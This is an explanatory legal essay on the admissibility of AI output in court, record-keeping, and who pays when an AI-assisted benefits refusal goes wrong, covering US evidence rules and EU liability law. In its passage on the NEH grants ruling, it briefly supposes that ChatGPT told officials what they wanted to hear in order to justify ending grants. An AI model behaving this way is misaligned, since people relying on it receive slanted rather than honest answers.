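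Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 mainly want to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by offering AI output without an expert witness. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI outputs often work like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Opponents worry that the rule would do the opposite of what its drafters intend. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) says the rule's text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Some critics feared that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the existing rules already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

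Others doubt that courts need a new rule. The American Bar Association thinks the existing rules on experts are enough, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). A witness whose statement appears in U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative model's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. The witness and these two groups could both be right, because the witness looked only for generative AI, while police also use older kinds such as facial recognition. The claim that existing rules are enough seems weaker, because the committee itself thinks Rule 702 may not apply when a witness merely "pressed the button".

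The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed treating AI statements as hearsay. No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, according to the abstract of his article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them, and Bellin would extend that rule, with its many exceptions, to what an AI told them. Furman's committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a model. Bellin's approach may still be useful for casual evidence, such as a chatbot's opinion. A court would learn more about the checker from its error rate, which Rule 702's questions are better designed to bring out.

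Much of the evidence for attribution would avoid this dispute. If the claimant offers the refusal letter to show what the office sent her, she isn't asking the court to believe what the letter says. A log entry showing that the checker ran is similar. Reliability matters when a party relies on an AI's output being correct, as the office does with "no errors" and an expert does with a classifier that attributes the letter to Supplier B.

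### An expert who tested a different snapshot

Suppose the office's expert tests the reader model in November on 200 payslips with yearly totals and finds two errors. By then the office has replaced version 2.1, which it used in March, with version 2.2. If version 2.1 would have made 30 errors on the same payslips, the test understates the March error rate by a factor of 15.

Rule 702 requires an expert to apply the method reliably to the facts of the case, which gives the claimant a good objection even though the rule doesn't mention versions. The draft note to Rule 707 is more direct. It would have judges consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar" to the case, which records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. An office that called a model through an alias and deleted its fact sheets would do badly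 on the last two questions.

In cases about older software, courts have tied their findings to specific versions. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a breath-testing device running firmware version 3.11 was generally reliable, but ordered changes to the software. In the Horizon litigation, the judge, Fraser, assessed successive versions of the system separately and found the original much less robust than the one in use by the time of the trial. Neither court would have accepted evidence about the latest version as conclusive proof of how an earlier one behaved.

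Evidence about one snapshot can still help with another if the expert shows how the two compare. The best way to do this is to run both on the same payslips. If the March snapshot is gone, the expert could test several from before and after it. If five neighbouring snapshots all misread between 12% and 18% of the payslips, it would be reasonable to expect a similar error rate from the March snapshot. If their error rates ranged from 1% to 15%, the expert could say very little about the March snapshot. A supplier's assurance that an update was minor is weaker evidence, because small changes can affect rare inputs such as payslips with two totals.

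Even with the right snapshot, the expert has to use the instructions and settings in force on 10 March, because different ones could change the model's output.

### Trade secrets and the right to contest a decision

Litigants often can't test the software without its owner's cooperation. US courts can order a party to disclose trade secrets under a protective order, which limits who may see them. But courts have disagreed about how much information a person needs to contest a decision.

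Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that estimates each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and it planned to dismiss teachers who rated badly. SAS kept its method secret, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also said it couldn't simply correct one teacher's score, because recalculating it might change everybody else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), a federal court let the teachers take their due process claim to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them dismissed. The judge wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the company's secrets intact. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

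*K.W. v. Armstrong* is closer to the refused benefit claim. Idaho had used a formula to set the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell. The state first withheld the formula as a trade secret but had to disclose it during the case. The claimants' lawyers could then show that the state had built it from badly flawed data. In 2016 the court ruled that the tool was unreliable and that the state had violated due process, partly because its notices didn't explain the cuts well enough for people to challenge them.

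The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more willing to accept secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that rated him a high risk of reoffending. The report came from COMPAS, a commercial program whose developer wouldn't reveal how it weighted its factors. The court upheld the sentence because the score hadn't determined it and Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score. It required future reports to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.

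Checking the inputs would not have helped the claimant much, because she already has her payslip and knows it's correct. The error came later, in the fact sheet or the letter, so she needs the intermediate records that Loomis didn't get.

European law gives the person affected by a decision a stronger right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then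 decides how much the person may see.

That right applies only to solely automated decisions. The office would point to its caseworker's signature to argue that this decision wasn't one, although the same court ruled in 2023 that a score can be an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it. If the right does apply, the office could perhaps satisfy it by telling the claimant that the system took 3,280 as her monthly income and would have approved her claim at 1,640. She could win her appeal with that information, but it wouldn't identify the snapshot or the route, so it would be much less useful in a dispute between the contractor and Supplier B.

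### A ruling on ChatGPT and humanities grants

In May 2026, a federal judge in New York issued one of the most detailed rulings on an agency's use of a generative model, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had terminated more than 1,400 of the endowment's grants to scholars and organisations in April 2025.

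One of the officials, Justin Fox, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He never defined DEI, and testified he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced building codes. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that he and a colleague used to choose grants for termination. The endowment's acting chairman, whose name was on the termination notices, testified that he hadn't known ChatGPT was used.

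The court nearly didn't learn of it either. A US court reviewing an agency's decision looks at the "whole record", which includes everything the decision-makers considered directly or indirectly. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. McMahon found this incomplete and ordered more, and the government then produced about 3,700, including material on the use of ChatGPT. She ruled for the plaintiffs on constitutional grounds and because DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) noted how heavily she relied on the prompts and outputs to reconstruct the decisions.

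The prompts were therefore still available more than a year later, and the court could quote them exactly. In her account of the facts, McMahon calls the tool only "ChatGPT", which offered several models at the time. She didn't need to know which one the officials had used, because the plaintiffs' case was about what the officials had asked and what they did with the answers.

She suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed that the officials wanted reasons to end grants and supplied them. An expert could test this by rerunning the descriptions with the original question and a neutral one, but would need the snapshot of the model that the officials used. Asking the model for its reasons would not replace this test because, as The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out, the reason a model gives may not be the one it used. Ascher concludes more broadly in *A Judicial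 Wakeup Call on Government by AI* that a model may be unsuitable for a task if the agency has no practical way to check its output.

Courts have also learned of prompts by accident. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* that body-camera footage showed an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a brief sentence and several images. She said this practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain inaccuracies in their reports. Her footnote doesn't identify the model behind ChatGPT, and the footage of the encounter was in any case better evidence of what had happened.

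In the benefits case, McMahon's ruling would make it hard to leave the standing instructions, the fact sheet and the draft letter out of the record. It is less clear whether the router's scores belong in it. The caseworker never saw them, so the office could argue that no decision-maker considered them, even indirectly. The claimant could reply that the scores determined which draft the caseworker received.

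### The benefits log in court

If the contractor had kept the full log described earlier, with Supplier B's fallback writing the letter, its main entries and the tests based on them might fare like this in a US federal court:

| Evidence | What it could prove | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model, "drafter-large" | What the software asked for | It doesn't show which model answered |
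| Responding snapshot and request b-377 | Which model Supplier B reported | Only Supplier B can say what its servers ran |
| Fact sheet listing 3,280 as monthly pay | What the drafting model read | Few, unless the office offers it to prove her income |
| Router's scores and threshold | Why the claim went to the large model | Trade secrecy, which a protective order could address |
| Checker's result, no errors | That the checker ran and found nothing | It needs proof of reliability if the office says the letter was correct |
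| Signature at 11:06 | Who signed, and when | It doesn't show that the caseworker read the payslip |
| Reruns of reader version 2.1 | How often it makes this mistake | The settings or software may have changed since March |
| Classifier that compares writing styles | Which supplier's model is more likely | Its error rate may be too high |

The contractor's engineer could probably authenticate the first five with one certificate if it described the March software and explained when the software filled in each field. A separate certificate from Supplier B would be better evidence of Supplier B's snapshot, because the contractor knows only what Supplier B returned.

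Most of these entries aren't hearsay under current law, because software rather than a person made them. But a caseworker's typed note, "payslip checked", is hearsay if the office offers it to prove that somebody checked the payslip, so the office would need an exception, such as the one for routine business records. The claimant could offer the same note against the office without an exception, because the hearsay rule doesn't exclude an opposing party's own statements.

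The single line that the office actually has would easily pass the first test, because it is a genuine record and an engineer could certify how the software made it. The claimant can use it, with the letter and the payslip, to show that the office ran an AI system and refused her on a wrong figure. But it doesn't let the contractor show that Supplier A's large model wrote the letter, and Supplier A could establish why by questioning the engineer.

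## Who answers for a decision when the model cannot be identified?

The office can't tell from the name "drafter-large" which model wrote the refusal letter, and by November the evidence that could have identified it may be gone. Somebody still has to pay the claimant, repair the system and bear the cost. People disagree about how much these responsibilities depend on identifying the model.

### Holding the agency responsible

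One view is that the public body answers for its decision whatever tool it used. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues for enforceable accountability whether an agency or its vendor uses the AI. One of his examples is a screening system that wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious and delays payment to the applicant.

The best argument for holding the office responsible is that it would otherwise gain from keeping poor records, since it could excuse itself whenever nobody knew which model was wrong. The office also chose the system, and only the office has the legal power to refuse a claim.

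The argument is stronger when a caseworker signs the decision. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-funded study of regulated businesses, concludes that responsibility doesn't shift when AI only presents information and a person decides. Staff may start approving whatever the AI suggests, but the organisation is responsible for preventing that.

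This works well for the claimant's appeal, which she can win with her payslip alone.

### What the office can't do without knowing the model

The other view is that paying one claimant leaves most of the problem unsolved. The office also has to find other people it wrongly refused, correct the fault and recover its costs.

Suppose the office refused 6,000 claims between January and June, and a caseworker needs ten minutes to compare a letter with a payslip. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours. If records showed that only Supplier B's fallback model made this mistake, and that it wrote 120 of the refusals, the check would take 20 hours. Without attribution, the office could still find everyone affected by checking every refusal, but it might check only a sample to save time and miss people who never appealed.

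The office can also prevent some errors without knowing their source, for example by having the checker read the payslip. But the faulty model would stay in use and might make mistakes that the checker doesn't catch.

Recovering costs depends most on attribution. Supplier A has a good defence if Supplier B may have written the letter, and both suppliers have one if the reader model caused the error. The office should pay the claimant first and investigate afterwards, so that she doesn't have to wait for her money while the companies argue.

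Reed and colleagues propose something similar for regulated businesses. The business using the AI would keep the main responsibility, but regulators would also hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is fairer than holding only the business responsible, but assessing those four factors requires much of the evidence that is missing when the model cannot be identified.

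### Why the responsible organisation lacks the evidence

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the "many hands" problem. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that online services make the problem harder. A company that once bought a component and built it into a product now sends data to another company, which keeps control of the component. Cobbe and her colleagues call the resulting network an *algorithmic supply chain*. The companies involved can differ from one request to the next, as when a fallback brings in Supplier B.

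An organisation in the chain usually knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps which companies those deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the *accountability horizon*. The benefits office knows the contractor but may not know whose cloud Supplier A uses. Supplier A may not know that the letters its model writes determine whether people can pay their rent.

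The same applies to instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that several organisations can add system prompts to one request, and each can see only its own. If Supplier A put a general instruction to "keep figures brief" before the office's prompt, neither the office nor the contractor could read the full text the model received.

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, November 2026) argues that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation has a legal duty, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to explain a decision. Businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model's version, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. The benefits office has even less, because it deleted the fact sheet.

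Cobbe and colleagues note that European data protection law gives people a right to know who received their personal data. If the claimant asked, a full answer would tell her whether Supplier B received her fact sheet, and so whether its model could have written the letter. But an organisation that doesn't know the recipients' names can give categories instead, such as "AI suppliers", which wouldn't help her.

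Suppliers have little reason to close these gaps voluntarily. Large suppliers depend on each customer much less than the customer depends on them, so they can impose standard contracts that disclaim liability for what happens through their services. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the many-hands problem has already led to arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without proof that it was careless. Cobbe and colleagues want accountability to follow actual control, though they don't propose a specific rule. They warn that holding the wrong company responsible can shield the one that controls the technology.

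### When a party has lost the records

US federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence, under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Joseph's *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains the conditions, which all have to be met:

1. The party should have kept the information because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable.
2. It lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it.
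3. Nobody can restore or replace the information.

The office deleted the fact sheet on 8 June, five months before the claimant appealed, so it would argue that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. She could reply that federal records law required the office to keep evidence that protects people like her. According to Joseph, breaking such a law can help persuade a court that a lawsuit was foreseeable, but doesn't prove it. If Supplier B still had a copy of the fact sheet, the information wouldn't be lost and the rule wouldn't apply.

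If the conditions are met and the loss harmed the claimant's case, the court can do only what is necessary to repair that harm. It might stop the office from arguing that the fact sheet was correct, or let a jury hear how the office lost it.

Stronger measures, such as presuming that the fact sheet would have hurt the office's case, require proof that the office meant to deprive her of it. Even gross negligence isn't enough, according to Allman (2024) in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*. In one of his examples, a court found no such intent because the deletion was "just as likely" to have come from inattention. In another, a company made no effort to save phone data until at least seven months after its instruction to preserve evidence, and an appeals court upheld the finding of bad faith because the company had no convincing explanation. Routine deletion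 in June looks more like the first case, but letting deletion continue after the appeal would look more like the second.

The rule binds only parties to the lawsuit, but a party with a contractual right to another company's records may count as controlling them. Courts have penalised a party that stopped paying a storage company, which then deleted the party's data. An office whose contract gives it access to Supplier A's logs should therefore ask for them as soon as it expects a dispute.

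Rule 37(e) also doesn't cover records that never existed, such as the router's scores, which the contractor's software didn't save. Under this rule alone, a company that logs nothing is safer than one that logs everything and deletes it carelessly.

### When an agency can't explain its decision

A court reviewing an agency's decision doesn't always need the missing record. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court required agencies to give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to the decision. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), a court judges the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so the agency can't defend it later with a better reason.

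The refusal letter gives a reason, an income of 3,280, and the payslip shows that this figure is wrong. The case would be harder if the letter gave only "risk score 0.91", because the office might be unable to give any reason for the refusal without the model and its inputs. A court could then set the decision aside for lack of an explanation, without finding out which model produced the score.

This remedy usually sends the case back to the agency for a new decision. If the agency ran the claim through the same system again, it could repeat the mistake. A court or appeal body can reduce that risk by telling the agency to have a person decide the claim from the original documents.

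### Limits on suing the state

Getting a decision reversed is easier than getting compensation for its effects. Suppose the allowance is 400 a month and went unpaid for eight months, and the claimant had to leave her flat as a result, which cost her another 900. She could probably recover the 3,200 in unpaid allowance, but recovering the 900 is much less certain.

In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), people whose disability benefits had been wrongly stopped got them back, then sued officials for the distress and the loss of food and shelter in the meantime. The US Supreme Court rejected the damages claim because Congress had created an appeal system that did not provide damages. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, from the late 1980s, the English Court of Appeal ruled that an official who refused unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care, and that the claimant's remedy was the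 statutory appeal.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some negligence by its employees. It doesn't cover negligence by contractors, and it protects many policy choices, which might include buying an AI system. Attribution could therefore matter to the claimant herself. She might have a claim against the government if a caseworker carelessly typed the wrong figure, although she would still face other exceptions. If the contractor's router caused the error, the government could argue that she has sued the wrong party.

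She could sue the contractor instead, but she has no contract with it, and negligence law in many countries gives little protection against purely financial losses. In practice, then, the agency only partly answers for its decisions, because it has to correct the decision but may not have to pay for all the damage.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) avoids part of the attribution problem by making companies liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products, including the benefits system as it ran in March, although an old system can count as a new product if it is substantially modified.

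The new directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use through the cloud. A company that builds a system is liable for defective components it chose to include, and so are the companies that made them. An injured person could sue the contractor that built the system without knowing which model failed. If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can divide the cost among themselves.

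She still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive helps in three ways:

| What happens | Effect |
|---|---|
| She presents a plausible claim | The defendant must disclose relevant evidence it holds |
| The defendant fails to disclose it, the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or it obviously malfunctions | The court presumes a defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes whichever she can't prove |

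The defendant can challenge each presumption with evidence. According to the introductory notes to the European Union's directive, called recitals, a claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works, and a defendant may have to compile existing evidence into a new document. A contractor with scattered server logs could therefore have to assemble a readable account of the route.

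The recitals treat a product without legally required logging as breaking a safety rule. This is much stricter on missing records than Rule 37(e), because a company can't protect itself by never creating them. But the AI Act's logging duty for benefits systems doesn't start until 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For about a year, this presumption will apply only where another law requires logging.

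The disclosure duty also has a gap, because it applies only to the defendant. The directive targets companies in the supply chain, so a public office that merely uses a system will usually not be a defendant. If the claimant sues the contractor, whether she can get the office's records depends on national law.

Knowing which snapshot was used can still help a claimant. In its 2015 *Boston Scientific* ruling, summarised in Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the EU Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could be defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the individual device was faulty. The new directive's recitals keep this idea. A court might treat all uses of one snapshot the same way, though no ruling has yet established this. The claimant would first have to show that her case involved that snapshot, which an alias can prevent. Supplier A's later release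 of a better model wouldn't be enough to show that the old one was defective.

The directive's main limitation is that it covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data that people don't use professionally. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy doesn't create a claim by itself.

| Result of a government decision or system | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
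| An unpaid housing allowance | No |
| A fraud score that discriminates against an ethnic group | No |
| A supplier's exposure of a claimant's payslip | No |
| A medically recognised depression after a refusal | Perhaps, if she can link it to a defect |
| An injury because defective hospital software delayed treatment | Yes |
| Family photographs that a defective public app destroys | Yes, if their loss costs money |

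Most wrong decisions about benefits, visas or taxes therefore fall outside it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier to prove under national law, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted liability rules back, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The AI Act regulates AI systems but creates no general right to compensation, so relying on it doesn't help the claimant much.

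### Dividing a loss that nobody can trace

Courts have sometimes made defendants pay when nobody could identify which of them caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and one of them hit him. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that his shot hadn't caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman sue several makers of a harmful drug her mother had taken, and made each liable in proportion to its share of the market.

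If courts applied the second approach to 10 March, when Supplier B wrote 100 of the office's 1,000 letters, Supplier B would pay 10% of the claimant's loss and Supplier A 90%. Courts would have good reason to hesitate, because the drug companies had all sold the same harmful product. Here one drafting model may have been sound, or the reader may have caused the error before either drafting model saw the claim.

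A contract can settle this in advance, most simply by making the contractor answer to the office for the whole system, including the models it chose. The office then has to prove only that the system made the error. The contractor, which runs the router, has a reason to keep records because they let it recover money from suppliers.

The contract could also specify who pays if a record is missing. For example, if the contractor promised to log the responding snapshot and didn't, it would bear the loss from any drafting error unless it could show that another party caused the error. The office would accept the same rule for the fact sheets it must keep. If everyone kept the agreed records and the cause was still unclear, the parties could divide the cost in fixed proportions, or by measured causal shares if they had agreed on the baseline.

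Such terms are harder to get from a large model company. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. At 2.2 cents a letter, Supplier A would earn only $2,200 a year even from 100,000 letters. If rechecking 6,000 claims took 1,000 hours at $40 an hour, the office would spend $40,000, and the contractor could recover at most $2,200 of it from Supplier A. Perfect attribution wouldn't raise that limit, so the office should negotiate a higher one or treat the rest as a cost of using the system.

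US agencies face further limits. The standard federal clause for commercial purchases has long exempted suppliers from liability for consequential losses from accepted products unless a warranty expressly covers them. The cost of rechecking thousands of claims might count as such a loss. Agencies also generally can't promise to cover a supplier's losses without limit, because they may not commit money Congress hasn't provided.

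Under the EU directive, companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. They can still divide the cost between themselves, and a contractor can agree not to recover money from a small software company whose component failed. Such an agreement makes it easier for small companies to sell components, but the contractor then pays for the fault even if it can tell from its logs which component caused it.
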